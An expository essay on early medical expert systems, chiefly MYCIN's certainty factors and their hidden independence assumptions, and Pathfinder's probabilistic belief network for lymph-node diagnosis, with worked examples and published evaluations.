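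Pancreatic cancer and inflammation of the pancreas can look alike on a scan. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis*, a recent meta-analysis, pooled eight studies in which programs and clinicians assessed the same patients. The programs correctly identified 88% of the cancers and 88% of the cases of inflammation, compared with 77% and 80% for the clinicians. However, the studies used different kinds of scan and clinicians of varying experience, none included a formal paired test of the difference, and in some reports radiologists did as well as the program. The programs' advantage also has a different source from the one Meehl described, because a program that reads the scan itself may do better by detecting more in the image, by weighing what it detects more consistently, or both. Comparing final diagnoses does not show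 how much each contributes.

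## MYCIN: an expert system that set probability theory aside

The surgeons in Leeds could count how often each finding occurred in each of seven diseases. At Stanford University in the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues had few such counts for MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. They drew most of the program's knowledge from specialists and used a measure they devised, the certainty factor, in place of probabilities. MYCIN gave good advice, which casts doubt on whether the rules of probability are the right standard for such a task.

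### Why the designers left probability

The team had first planned to use probabilities. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the team's book about MYCIN, the specialists described their inferences with phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". Numbers from 0 to 1, combined by Bayes's theorem, seemed a natural way to record these.

One obstacle was the number of probabilities needed. If a patient may have any combination of n diseases, there are 2^n possible diagnoses. Henrion and colleagues calculate that m yes-or-no findings then require 2^n × (2^m - 1) probabilities, in addition to the base rates. Ten diseases and ten findings would need more than a million. The simple Bayes model, which the Leeds program used, needs only 109. But its critics, who called it "Idiot's Bayes", expected the errors from its assumptions to grow as programs covered more of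 medicine. Heckerman and colleagues mention one program whose accuracy fell significantly as the number of findings rose, because the findings were not independent.

The experts raised another objection. One of MYCIN's rules gave a weight of 0.7 to the conclusion that an organism was a streptococcus if it had a certain appearance under the microscope. If that weight were a probability, the same evidence would have to give a probability of 0.3 that the organism was something else. Shortliffe and Buchanan reported in 1975 that an expert who accepted such a rule would not accept this implication.

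The expert was right about the evidence, and his point is consistent with probability theory. Suppose that 20% of such organisms are streptococci and that the microscope evidence raises the probability to 70%. The probability of some other organism then falls from 80% to 30%, so the evidence counts against it. The 30% is left over from the initial 80%. The objection arises only if one number has to express both how probable a conclusion is and how far the evidence has changed its probability. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats this distinction as important for anyone designing or describing such a system.

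### Rules and certainty factors

MYCIN stored its knowledge as several hundred rules, such as "if the organism is gram-positive and grows in clumps, then it is Staphylococcus". Most rules had a certainty factor, a number between -1 and 1 for how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. Shortliffe and Buchanan defined a positive factor as the rise in probability divided by the largest rise possible. In the streptococcus example this is (0.7 - 0.2) / (1 - 0.2), or 0.625. They defined a negative factor as the fall divided by the largest fall possible. This answered the expert's objection, because the same evidence now counted against "some other organism", with a factor of -0.625.

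When two rules with factors x and y led to the same conclusion, the program combined them as follows:

- both positive: x + y - xy
- both negative: x + y + xy
- opposite signs: (x + y) / (1 - the smaller of |x| and |y|)

If the conclusion of one rule was the evidence for another, the program multiplied the factors. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman 2013, the online edition of a 1985 paper) gives an example from outside medicine. Liking parties suggests that someone is an extrovert, with a factor of 0.8, and liking solo backpacking trips suggests the opposite, with a factor of -0.5. Together they give (0.8 - 0.5) / (1 - 0.5) = 0.6. If being an extrovert suggests doing social work with a factor of 0.4, the factor for social work is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

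The formula for opposite signs replaced an earlier method that had a flaw. The program originally totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine favourable rules might give 0.999, and a single unfavourable rule with a factor of -0.8 would reduce this to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so one rule could cancel all the others, and this occasionally led to wrong conclusions. Bill van Melle, a member of the team, introduced the new formula in about 1977, which gives 0.995 for the same evidence.

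### The likelihood ratio behind the factor

The original definition did not fit the formulas for combining factors. Heckerman imagines a hypothesis with a probability of 40%, one finding with a factor of 0.7 and another with a factor of -0.5. Under the definition, the first finding raises the probability to 82% and the second then halves it to 41%. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 20% and then rises to 76%. A diagnosis should not depend on which finding the doctor happens to mention first. Heckerman therefore set this definition aside and started from the properties that Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted certainty factors to have, such as giving the same result in any order. He found that a measure with these properties has to be a function of the likelihood ratio, written here as L. Many functions qualify, and this one also agrees with MYCIN's formulas for combining two rules:

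CF = (L - 1) / L if L is at least 1

CF = L - 1 if L is less than 1

Two findings that each have a likelihood ratio of 4 then have factors of 0.75. MYCIN combines these into 0.75 + 0.75 - 0.5625 = 0.9375. Bayes's theorem multiplies the two ratios to get 16, and the factor for a ratio of 16 is 15/16, which is also 0.9375. The results always agree, because x + y - xy equals 1 - (1 - x)(1 - y), and 1 - x is 1/L. Van Melle changed the formula for practical reasons, but his repair also brought it into line with Bayes's theorem. Factors of 0.999 and -0.8 correspond to ratios of 1,000 and 1/5, whose product is 200, and a ratio of 200 has a factor of 0.995, the same result his formula gives.

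This reading describes what the factors would have to mean for the arithmetic to be right, but the specialists may have meant something else. Some factors also reflected how dangerous an organism was. For example, a rule about burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, which is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. Other factors reflected how much a rule's author trusted it. Multiplying factors along a chain also only approximates the rules of probability.

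The designers had left probability partly to escape its independence assumptions, but multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the findings are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Heckerman and colleagues wrote that the alternative methods "merely obscured the assumptions". With more than two possible diagnoses, the hidden assumptions are even stricter than those of the simple Bayes model. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), a paper from the 1980s, shows this with three urns. One holds equal numbers of black and white balls, one only white balls and one only black. Someone picks an urn at random and draws balls from it, replacing each one. If the first ball is black, the probability of the mixed urn does not change, so the factor is 0. But if a white ball came first, a black one proves that the urn is the mixed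 one, and the factor is 1. The simple Bayes model handles this correctly because the draws are independent given a particular urn. They are not independent given only that the urn is *not* the mixed one, since the two remaining urns have opposite contents. No single number for the rule "if black, then the mixed urn" can therefore be right in both cases.

### Appendicitis or a ruptured pregnancy

Much of the appeal of rules was that an author could add or remove one without rewriting the rest. Heckerman and Horvitz point out that this can mean either that the program still runs or that the other rules remain true. Both hold in logic, where two parallel lines do not meet, whatever else one learns about them. Uncertain rules may not remain true, because new information can change how strongly the old evidence supports a conclusion.

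Heckerman and colleagues illustrate this with the rule "if peritonitis, then appendicitis", with a factor of 0.7. Peritonitis is an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen. An inflamed appendix can cause it, but so can a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo has grown outside the womb. Vaginal bleeding points to the ectopic pregnancy. These invented figures for 1,000 women with abdominal pain fit the rule's factor of 0.7:

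| | All | With peritonitis | With bleeding | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 200 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Ruptured ectopic pregnancy | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Anything else | 700 | 40 | 70 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 | 170 | 78 |
| Share with appendicitis | 20% | 45% | 12% | 13% |

Half of the women with appendicitis have peritonitis, compared with 15% of the others. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3.33, and the factor is 0.7.

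Now suppose that the doctor knows only that a patient is bleeding. Bleeding raises the probability of peritonitis from 22% to 46%, a factor of about 0.67. A program that applies its rules one after the other multiplies this by 0.7 and gets 0.47 in favour of appendicitis. But the probability of appendicitis has fallen from 20% to 12%, so the correct factor is -0.47, which is equally strong but counts against appendicitis.

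The rule also fails if the doctor has confirmed the peritonitis by examination. Among women who are bleeding, the correct factor is only 0.09, because the ectopic pregnancy already explains the peritonitis, which therefore barely helps identify appendicitis. The rule's author could add "and there is no bleeding", but would have to revise the rule again for every other disease that causes peritonitis and for every sign of those diseases. Rules would then lose the convenience that made them attractive.

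Members of the MYCIN team had seen the difficulty early. In a 1976 internal message, William Clancey, then a student on the project, doubted that anyone could "assign facts a weighting that is independent of the entire context". He preferred rules that combined several related observations into one condition, so an expert could judge them together.

Heckerman and Shwe's *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (2013; first published 1993) measured how much this can matter in 20 difficult published cases. Pathologists had established the true diseases, often several in one patient. The paper applied three models to the same underlying probabilities. One was equivalent to MYCIN's formula for combining rules. Another, the simple Bayes model, allows only one disease per patient. The third, the "noisy-OR" model, lets each disease independently cause a finding, so when one disease already explains a finding,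 that finding is weaker evidence for the others. In the first case, the patient had four diseases, and the noisy-OR model gave five diseases a probability above one half. The model equivalent to MYCIN's formula did so for 43 of the 50 diseases that the noisy-OR model ranked highest, because it did not discount findings that other diseases already explained. The simple Bayes model erred in the other direction and gave no disease a probability above one half, since it allows only one. The noisy-OR model was the best overall but far from reliable, and in three cases it ranked the true disease 74th or lower.

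### Should a program reason as experts do?

MYCIN's builders wanted a program that made decisions as good as an expert's and that physicians could understand. When Patrick Suppes, a philosopher on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed them to say whether they were modelling how physicians think or how they ought to think, they answered that they were doing neither. Some other researchers, unlike MYCIN's builders, defended certainty factors as closer to human reasoning than probability theory.

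Psychologists had shown that people depart from Bayes's theorem, but Heckerman and colleagues knew of no study showing that people reason with anything like certainty factors instead. When they compared the two methods for the Pathfinder project, the simple Bayes model agreed with an expert's diagnoses better than certainty factors did, and they concluded that it was the more descriptive method. This is only weak evidence about how the expert thought, since a formula can reproduce a person's answers without following the same steps.

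If certainty factors do resemble human judgement, they may share one of its mistakes, because they record changes in belief and leave out the base rate, much as people often do. The team defended this by arguing that MYCIN mostly had to identify an organism from a long list, and that each organism had a similarly small probability before any evidence. But the program used the same method for yes-or-no questions, where one answer must start with a probability of at least one half.

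Rules also require experts to judge evidence in an awkward direction, from the finding to the disease. Heckerman and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are more comfortable judging how often a disease causes a finding, though the Leeds clinicians were poor at estimates of this kind. Such frequencies also tend to stay the same from place to place, which is a stronger reason to prefer them. For example, the share of appendicitis patients who develop peritonitis depends mainly on the disease, but the share of peritonitis patients who have appendicitis also depends on how common the other causes are locally.

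There is a better case for imitating what experts know and how they explain it. MYCIN could justify its advice by showing a doctor the rules it had used. But this benefit comes from writing knowledge in readable pieces and does not depend on how the program combines the numbers.

### MYCIN and the specialists

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose difficult and varied cases from a county hospital's records. The researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. All prescribed treatment before anyone had identified the organism. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated these prescriptions and the treatment each patient had received.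 They did not know who had written each prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

| | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most raters | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Faculty specialists (average of five) | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
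| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest share of acceptable ratings, with 52 out of 80 against 50 for the best faculty member, but ten cases are enough to show only that it did about as well as the specialists. The raters also disagreed with one another. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the raters, while the other four judged it unacceptable because they would have added a second drug. Victor Yu, the first author, had developed the program's meningitis rules, but the blinding protected the ratings from any bias on his part.

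Like MYCIN, the county hospital's doctors never missed a treatable organism, but they achieved this partly by prescribing more drugs than MYCIN did. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

Yu and colleagues attribute the program's success to detailed, current knowledge and a systematic search that never left out a rare disease. Five of the seven failures to cover a treatable organism came from a single patient with tuberculous meningitis, whose headache and other symptoms had lasted a week, an important clue. Neither the knowledge nor the search depends on certainty factors. The evaluation shows that a program can give expert advice without explicit probabilities, but it did not test whether using them with the same knowledge would have improved the advice.

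### How much the numbers mattered

MYCIN's certainty factors used a scale with 1,000 steps between 0 and 1. In 1979 Clancey and Gregory Cooper rounded every rule's factor to a scale with far fewer steps, reran the same ten cases, and recorded what changed.

| Steps between 0 and 1 | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
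| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even when every factor had to be 0, 0.5 or 1, seven of the ten patients would have received the same treatment. One reason is that MYCIN did little arithmetic with its factors, because its chains of rules were short and often only one rule led to a given conclusion. Errors therefore had few chances to multiply. The other reason is that a single antibiotic can kill many kinds of organism, so the program could list the wrong organisms and still recommend the right drug.

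A probability matters to a decision only if changing it would change the best action. In the earlier factory example, stripping down a machine costs 200 and a breakdown costs 1,000, so the owner should pay for the work whenever the probability of a fault is above 20%. A badly calibrated aid that reports 90% when the true probability is 50% still leads to the right decision, while a much smaller error, such as reporting 15% when the true probability is 25%, leads the owner to skip work that is worth paying for.

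MYCIN did not have to name the single best diagnosis, because one drug could cover several possibilities. The team acknowledged that there would be reason to doubt the method if it had. Henrion and colleagues give the example of mononucleosis, which is fairly common and usually harmless, and Hodgkin's disease, a rarer cancer that can look similar in a lymph-node biopsy. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 for each, but mononucleosis has a base rate of 1 in 100 and Hodgkin's disease 1 in 10,000, both have a certainty factor of 0.75, while their probabilities are about 4% and 0.04%. No single treatment suits both diseases, and a program without base rates cannot show the doctor that mononucleosis is 100 times as likely.

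Approximate methods also do worse when the evidence is strong. In *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I*, a study from the 1980s, Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues (2013) tested PROSPECTOR, a program for finding mineral deposits that used probabilities but combined them by rough rules. They generated 800 small problems, each with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion, and compared the program's method with exact calculation. They kept only the 139 problems that suited PROSPECTOR's assumptions, because its errors on the others often exceeded 0.5. The average error in the probability on the remaining problems was only about 0.02, but the errors grew as the evidence became more informative. They were large in a realistic example where either of two rare signs made a deposit likely.

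Shortliffe later wrote about these limits with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which recommends the belief network, a graph whose arrows show which uncertain quantities depend directly on which. For the woman with abdominal pain, arrows would run from appendicitis and from ectopic pregnancy to peritonitis, and from ectopic pregnancy to bleeding. The expert states how probable each effect is, given its causes, and the program uses Bayes's theorem to reason back from the effects, so evidence for one cause automatically lowers the probability of the other. Designers no longer have to choose between a million probabilities and the assumption that all findings are independent, because they can include only the dependencies that matter. However, they again have to ask experts for probabilities.

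## Pathfinder: an expert system built on probability and utility

Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases, was an early attempt to build a belief network for a large field of medicine. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began work on it in 1983, and Heckerman and colleagues later used it to argue for normative expert systems in general. Pathfinder bears on two premises of that argument: that experts judge the parts of a problem better than the whole, and that an answer assembled from the parts is more accurate. Shortliffe wrote in the foreword to Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991) that the work had convinced him formal probability was practical in expert systems.

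### Reading a lymph node

A surgical pathologist examines tissue under a microscope and tells the patient's doctors which disease it shows. Lymph nodes are among the hardest tissues to read. In one study of almost 9,000 lymphomas, specialists changed general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases in as many as 65% of cases. In the 1980s, a patient with Hodgkin's disease had a 90% chance of a cure if treated at once, but less than a 20% chance if a pathologist mistook the cancer for a harmless infection and treatment began only when major symptoms appeared.

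Pathfinder covers more than 60 diseases and more than 130 features, about 100 of them visible under the microscope. Each feature has a fixed list of values. Necrosis (dead tissue), for example, can be absent, present or prominent. The program assumes that the tissue shows exactly one of the listed diseases. This is reasonable for lymph nodes, because two diseases in the same patient almost always affect different nodes or different parts of one node.

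Pathologists can make mistakes by misreading a slide or by combining their findings badly. Most of the work on Pathfinder addressed the second problem.

### A consultation

The program first lists the diseases with their base rates among patients who have had a lymph node removed. In an example from Heckerman and colleagues, the pathologist reports that follicles (round clusters of immune cells) fill more than 90% of the section. The program applies Bayes's theorem and reorders the list. The pathologist then adds that the follicles lie back to back and show prominent polarity, a visible difference between one side of each follicle and the other.

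The two leading diseases are now early AIDS and a harmless overgrowth of the follicles. The pathologist asks what to look for next, and the program suggests monocytoid cells, a type of white blood cell. It explains the suggestion with a chart showing that their absence would make the harmless condition slightly more likely relative to AIDS, while their presence would make it much less likely. Looking for them costs almost nothing. The pathologist reports that they are prominent, which leaves early AIDS as the only possible disease.

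Usually several diseases remain possible, and the pathologist stops when no further observation is worth making. The first version of Pathfinder used logical rules without probabilities and asked its questions in a fixed order. Many of them had nothing to do with the diseases still under consideration, which frustrated Bharat Nathwani, the pathologist who supplied most of the program's knowledge.

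### When the likelier diagnosis is the wrong one to act on

To choose the next question, the program needs to know how much a wrong diagnosis would matter. It stores a utility u(j, k) for every patient who has disease j and receives diagnosis k. The expected utility of diagnosis k is:

EU(k) = sum over all diseases j of P(j | findings) × u(j, k)

Heckerman and colleagues describe a patient with a 0.9 probability of mononucleosis, a usually harmless infection, and a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease. The team measured losses in micromorts, a unit devised by the decision analyst Ronald Howard. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. The losses in this table are invented, but the figure for a missed cancer reflects the fall in the cure rate from 90% to below 20%. Each loss excludes what the patient would suffer even with the correct diagnosis.

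| | Patient has mononucleosis (0.9) | Patient has Hodgkin's disease (0.1) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose mononucleosis | 0 | 700,000 | 70,000 |
| Diagnose Hodgkin's disease | 50,000 | 0 | 45,000 |

Mononucleosis is nine times as likely as Hodgkin's disease, but this patient is better off accepting treatment for Hodgkin's. With these losses, treatment is the better choice whenever the probability of Hodgkin's disease is above 50,000 / 750,000, or 6.7%.

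Treatment for Hodgkin's disease at that time was likely to leave a patient sterile and raised the risk of other cancers. Another patient, who hopes to have children, might put the loss from needless treatment at 100,000 micromorts instead of 50,000. The threshold then rises to 12.5%, and this patient should wait for clearer signs.

### What another observation is worth

An observation is useful to the extent that it may lead to a better diagnosis. For each feature f that the pathologist has not yet reported, the program calculates:

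value of f = sum over its values i of P(f = i | findings) × [EU of the best diagnosis after seeing i - EU of the present diagnosis after seeing i]

net value of f = value of f - cost of observing f

The value is never negative, since the pathologist can always keep the present diagnosis. The program recommends the feature with the highest net value, or recommends stopping if no feature has a net value above zero.

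Suppose a special stain is positive in 80% of patients with Hodgkin's disease and 10% of those with mononucleosis. For the first patient above, a positive result raises the probability of Hodgkin's disease to 47%, and a negative result lowers it to 2.4%, below the threshold. Using the stain reduces the expected loss from 45,000 to 18,500 micromorts, so its value is 26,500 micromorts. If the stain costs $500, or 25 micromorts at the rate the team used, the pathologist should clearly order it.

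Now suppose a feature occurs in 40% of patients with Hodgkin's disease and 20% of those with mononucleosis. Finding it raises the probability of Hodgkin's disease from 10% to 18%, and not finding it lowers the probability to just under 8%. Both figures are above 6.7%, so the diagnosis stays the same and the observation is worth nothing, even though it is relevant evidence.

This example also shows the limit of considering one feature at a time, as Pathfinder does. If there are two such features, independent given the disease, and both are absent, the probability falls to 5.9% and mononucleosis becomes the better diagnosis. Looking for both is worth 3,600 micromorts, but the program gives each a value of zero and would advise the pathologist to stop. It considers features one at a time because the number of possible sequences of observations grows exponentially with the number of features.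 Gorry and Barnett, who introduced the method in 1968, found that it did not significantly reduce the accuracy of their program for congenital heart disease. The Pathfinder team had not run a similar test, though the program's suggestions almost always impressed Nathwani.

### Putting a price on two weeks of antibiotics

The utilities had to cover outcomes as different as an unnecessary course of antibiotics and an untreated cancer. Howard's model treats the money a person would want for accepting a risk of death as proportional to that risk, but only when the risk is small, typically below one in 1,000. If the two were proportional at every level of risk, someone who wanted $1,000 to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death would agree to be killed for $10 million.

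Nathwani supplied the utilities. He said what he would pay to avoid various small chances of death, and his answers gave a typical price of $20 per micromort. At that price, if he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, the antibiotics count as a loss of 5 micromorts. For serious outcomes, he imagined a pill that would either cure him or kill him instantly and painlessly, and named the chance of death at which he would be indifferent between taking and refusing it.

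A specialist's preferences differ from a patient's. Specialists like to distinguish diseases that have the same treatment, because this helps research, and they fear embarrassment and lawsuits. To set these concerns aside, Nathwani imagined having each disease himself. In an earlier round of the same exercise, he had ranked the outcomes from bad to worse, then said "The dollar is forcing me to think very carefully!" as he changed the ranking considerably when he had to attach numbers.

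With about 60 diseases, there are 3,600 combinations of disease and diagnosis. The team reduced these to 1,296 by grouping diseases with the same treatment and outlook. They then calculated the utilities for more than 80% of those 1,296 from simpler judgements, such as the harm of delaying a treatment. The work still took about 60 hours.

### Why the program did not recommend a diagnosis

Pathfinder could have used these utilities to choose the best diagnosis, but its designers left this step out. They had found that the choice could change significantly when they replaced one patient's utilities with another's, as in the example of the patient who wants children. Interviewing every patient would have been too slow and expensive.

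Pathfinder's suggestions about what to observe were much less sensitive to the utilities. In an informal test, the team replaced the detailed utilities with a crude scale that scored a diagnosis 1 if it correctly called the disease benign or malignant and 0 otherwise, and the suggestions were often similar. One patient's preferences were therefore good enough for choosing what to observe, and people made the diagnosis.

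The restriction was sensible, but it limits what Pathfinder can show about normative systems. The program followed the normative rules in calculating probabilities and choosing observations, but left the doctors and the patient to weigh the risks. A doctor who reads "90% mononucleosis" and acts on the likelier disease without weighing those risks makes the mistake that expected utility is meant to prevent. Heckerman and colleagues hoped that pathologists would begin to report probabilities, and that everyone involved in a patient's care would eventually use a shared model to choose the treatment.

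### How one expert supplied the probabilities

Pathfinder's final network contains 74,854 probabilities, some as small as one in a million. The team could not have counted enough cases to measure them, so it relied on Nathwani's judgement. It designed several of its methods to make his judgements easier or more consistent.

One specialist called a certain type of cell "rare" if four square centimetres of tissue contained one to five of them, while another used the word for up to ten. Four specialists therefore agreed on an exact meaning for each value of each feature before Nathwani gave any probabilities.

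**Judging findings given diseases.** Nathwani insisted that he could judge how often a disease produces a finding much more reliably than how strongly a finding points to a disease. He also found these frequencies much easier to judge than likelihood ratios. Edwards's team had found likelihood ratios easier to judge with reports about war, where irrelevant details made the separate probabilities meaningless. Pathfinder's fixed lists of values exclude such details, which may explain the difference.

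At first Nathwani took one disease at a time and went through all the features. He later found he strongly preferred to take one feature at a time and compare its frequency across diseases, so he redid all his assessments in that order.

Nathwani had to estimate the probability of each colour of the material around the nucleus in large immune cells for each disease. The colour depends on the type of cell, so estimating these probabilities directly required him to average over the types in his head. In the network, he conditioned colour on cell type instead. He gave the probability of each type in each disease and the probability of each colour for each type and disease, and the computer did the averaging.

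#### Similarity networks

Nathwani could not at first say which features depended on one another. When asked about some pairs, he said that each feature helped to separate a different group of diseases and that he had never thought about the two together. Heckerman invented the similarity network so that an expert would need to compare only diseases that are easy to confuse.

He illustrates it with five causes of a sore throat. The expert links similar diseases, such as a viral infection and strep throat, until the links connect all five. For each linked pair, the expert supposes that the patient has one of the two and draws a small belief network of the features that help tell them apart. Whether the voice is muffled, for example, helps only to tell an infected tonsil from an abscess beside it. In the network for strep throat and viral infection, an arrow runs from the number of tonsils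 involved to the presence of pus, because the number affects the chance of pus even when one knows the disease. A computer then overlays the small networks to make one for all five diseases.

Heckerman proved that the combined network follows from the expert's statements under certain conditions, including that no probability is zero. Pathfinder contains many zeros, so the proof did not apply. Nathwani had to check the large network himself, which took more than eight hours and was, he said, "quite painful". Building the network took about 35 hours in all.

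#### Partitions

A finding often has the same probability in many diseases. In the sore-throat example, spots on the palate are likely in two of the diseases and unlikely in the other three, so the expert can give one estimate for each group instead of one for each disease. Heckerman called such a grouping a partition. Partitions let the computer fill in 61,118 of Pathfinder's probabilities, and Nathwani supplied the other 13,736.

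Grouping also removed meaningless differences between Nathwani's probabilities. The amount of dead tissue depends mainly on how fast a disease progresses. When Nathwani assessed the amount separately for each disease, he gave slightly different probabilities for diseases that progress equally fast. The program treated these differences as evidence, even though he could rarely reproduce any of his probabilities to more than one significant figure.

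### Where bias still got in

Nathwani gave the 13,736 probabilities in 39 hours, about ten seconds for each. Many were closely related, but this pace left little time to consider unusual cases. Small errors in the same direction also multiply, as they did in Phillips's study of newspaper editors.

Nathwani's most damaging errors were probabilities of zero. In tests of an early version, more than 10% of the diagnoses were wrong because he had given a probability of zero to a finding that was only unlikely in the patient's disease. The program multiplies the probabilities of the findings, so one zero rules out a disease whatever the other evidence. If he had entered 1 in 1,000 instead, two findings that each favoured the disease by 100 to 1 would have more than made up for the mistake. For example, he had said that certain clusters of cells never appear in most diseases, but he saw small numbers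 of them in unexpected cases while evaluating the program. Over the following year he watched for the clusters in his daily work and revised the figures.

A zero could also leave gaps elsewhere. If dead tissue is always present in cat-scratch disease, nobody needs to give the probabilities of other features in that disease when dead tissue is absent. But if the expert later changes the probability of its absence from zero to a small number, those figures become necessary and are easy to forget. At least one such gap remained in the final network and worsened one of its results in the evaluation.

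The arrows in the network also reflect one person's opinion. Heckerman suspected that specialists cope with a complex field by treating many features as unrelated, whether or not they are. A network that copies these simplifications includes any that are false. Heckerman answered that data could later correct these errors, which is true if someone collects the data.

### Simple Bayes against two rivals

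Before the team built the network, Pathfinder combined evidence in several ways. One used ideas from Dempster-Shafer theory, which can assign support to sets of hypotheses instead of giving each hypothesis a probability. The team replaced this method with the simple Bayes model without telling Nathwani, who noticed after a few cases that the program had become much better.

Heckerman (2013), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, the online edition of a paper from 1988, tested this impression formally. He selected 26 cases, all with different diagnoses, from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A trainee pathologist recorded the features, and three methods used them with the same probabilities. Nathwani read the list of features and gave his own probabilities for the diseases, first without seeing the programs' results and then with them. His second set,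 combined with his utilities, determined the standard diagnosis for each case. Heckerman dropped two cases and obtained these results from the other 24:

| | Cases matching the standard | Average loss from wrong diagnoses (micromorts) | Nathwani's rating (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 | 831 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood | 17 | 831 | 7.33 |
| Dempster-Shafer variant | 12 | 10,587 | 0.03 |

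The averages give more weight to common diseases. The Dempster-Shafer variant had a significantly greater loss than the others (p = 0.004). The gap of nearly 10,000 micromorts equals an extra risk of death of nearly 1%.

However, the experiment did not test the Dempster-Shafer theory in a form that its supporters would defend. Heckerman calls the variant "naive" and admits that he and his colleagues knew little about the subject when they devised it. It ignored evidence against a disease and counted the base rate again with every finding. Suppose one disease has a base rate of 90% and another 10%, and the pathologist reports ten findings that are equally common in both. The probabilities should not change, but this method raises the probability of the rarer disease to 39%. The experiment does show that a bad formula can give bad results even when the knowledge behind it is good, which some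 researchers had doubted.

The odds-likelihood method is a fairer comparison because it resembles MYCIN's formula for combining rules. It chose the standard diagnosis exactly as often as simple Bayes did. Nathwani preferred the probabilities from simple Bayes overall, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.07). Heckerman and colleagues relied on these ratings when they later wrote that simple Bayes was more accurate than certainty factors. In five cases, Nathwani preferred the odds-likelihood method. Heckerman suspected that both methods had counted related findings as separate evidence in those cases, which made simple Bayes too confident, while the odds-likelihood method's tendency to blur differences partly offset the mistake.

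Nathwani had found the lists of features in the two dropped cases confusing, but simple Bayes and odds-likelihood had also failed on them, giving every disease a probability of zero. With these cases included, simple Bayes would have matched the standard in at most 17 of 26. The Dempster-Shafer variant, which never ruled out a disease, might have matched it in up to 14.

Heckerman also tested whether choosing the diagnosis with the highest expected utility worked better than choosing the most likely one. The average loss fell by only 20 micromorts, from 831 to 811. In 20 of the 24 cases, at least 95% of the probability was on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so there was rarely a risk to weigh. Cases like the patient with a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease seem to have been uncommon once a pathologist had recorded all the notable features.

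### What the network added

In *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, Heckerman and Nathwani (1991) compared the belief network with the simple Bayes version on 53 referred cases to see whether the network was worth the extra work. A community pathologist who had recently trained with Nathwani entered the features. Nathwani saw the features and both sets of probabilities, without knowing which version had produced which set, and rated how well each matched his beliefs.

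| | Simple Bayes version | Network version |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the program | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities Nathwani supplied | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Average rating (0 to 10) | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Diagnoses matching the standard | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss (micromorts) | 340 | 16 |

The difference in ratings was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but the difference in losses was less certain (p = 0.08). At $20 per micromort, the network saved the average patient about $6,000. It had taken roughly 40 more hours to build, so if the builders charged a combined $400 an hour, it would pay for itself after three patients.

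This estimate is fragile. The simple version lost about 18,000 micromorts over the 53 cases, all in the six cases where its diagnosis differed from the standard. One or two serious errors could account for most of that loss. The price of a micromort is also uncertain. Nathwani had put it at $10 in the 1988 study, which would halve the saving.

Representing dependencies explicitly explains only part of the improvement. Heckerman and Nathwani examined the 12 cases in which the network's rating was higher by more than 1.5 points. In three, the pathologist had reported findings that depended on each other, so the simple version had counted some evidence twice. In five, Nathwani had given better probabilities when he could condition one feature on another. Partitions helped in four, and in two Nathwani had learned more since building the earlier version. Some cases had more than one of these causes.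 The simple version did better by the same margin in three other cases, although the team had tested and adjusted it on many more imaginary cases.

The five cases are the best evidence from Pathfinder that breaking a judgement into parts improves it. But Nathwani himself decided which result was better, so the cases show that breaking a judgement into parts led to answers he agreed with more. In Leeds, where researchers could compare clinicians' estimates with hospital records, using the estimates made the program significantly worse.

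### When the expert is the standard

Both experiments scored Pathfinder by its agreement with Nathwani, who had supplied its knowledge. An error in his medical beliefs would probably appear in both the program and the standard, and the program would get full credit for repeating it. If the program corrected a mistake in his reasoning, such as underweighting a base rate, the correction would be counted as an error. The case for normative systems rests on their ability to avoid experts' mistakes, which neither experiment could detect.

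Heckerman was aware of the problem. In the 1988 study he let Nathwani revise his probabilities after seeing the programs' results, hoping to remove gross errors such as overlooking a rare disease. Nathwani changed his mind very little. Perhaps he had made few errors, but people who reason incorrectly do not usually discover it just by seeing a different answer.

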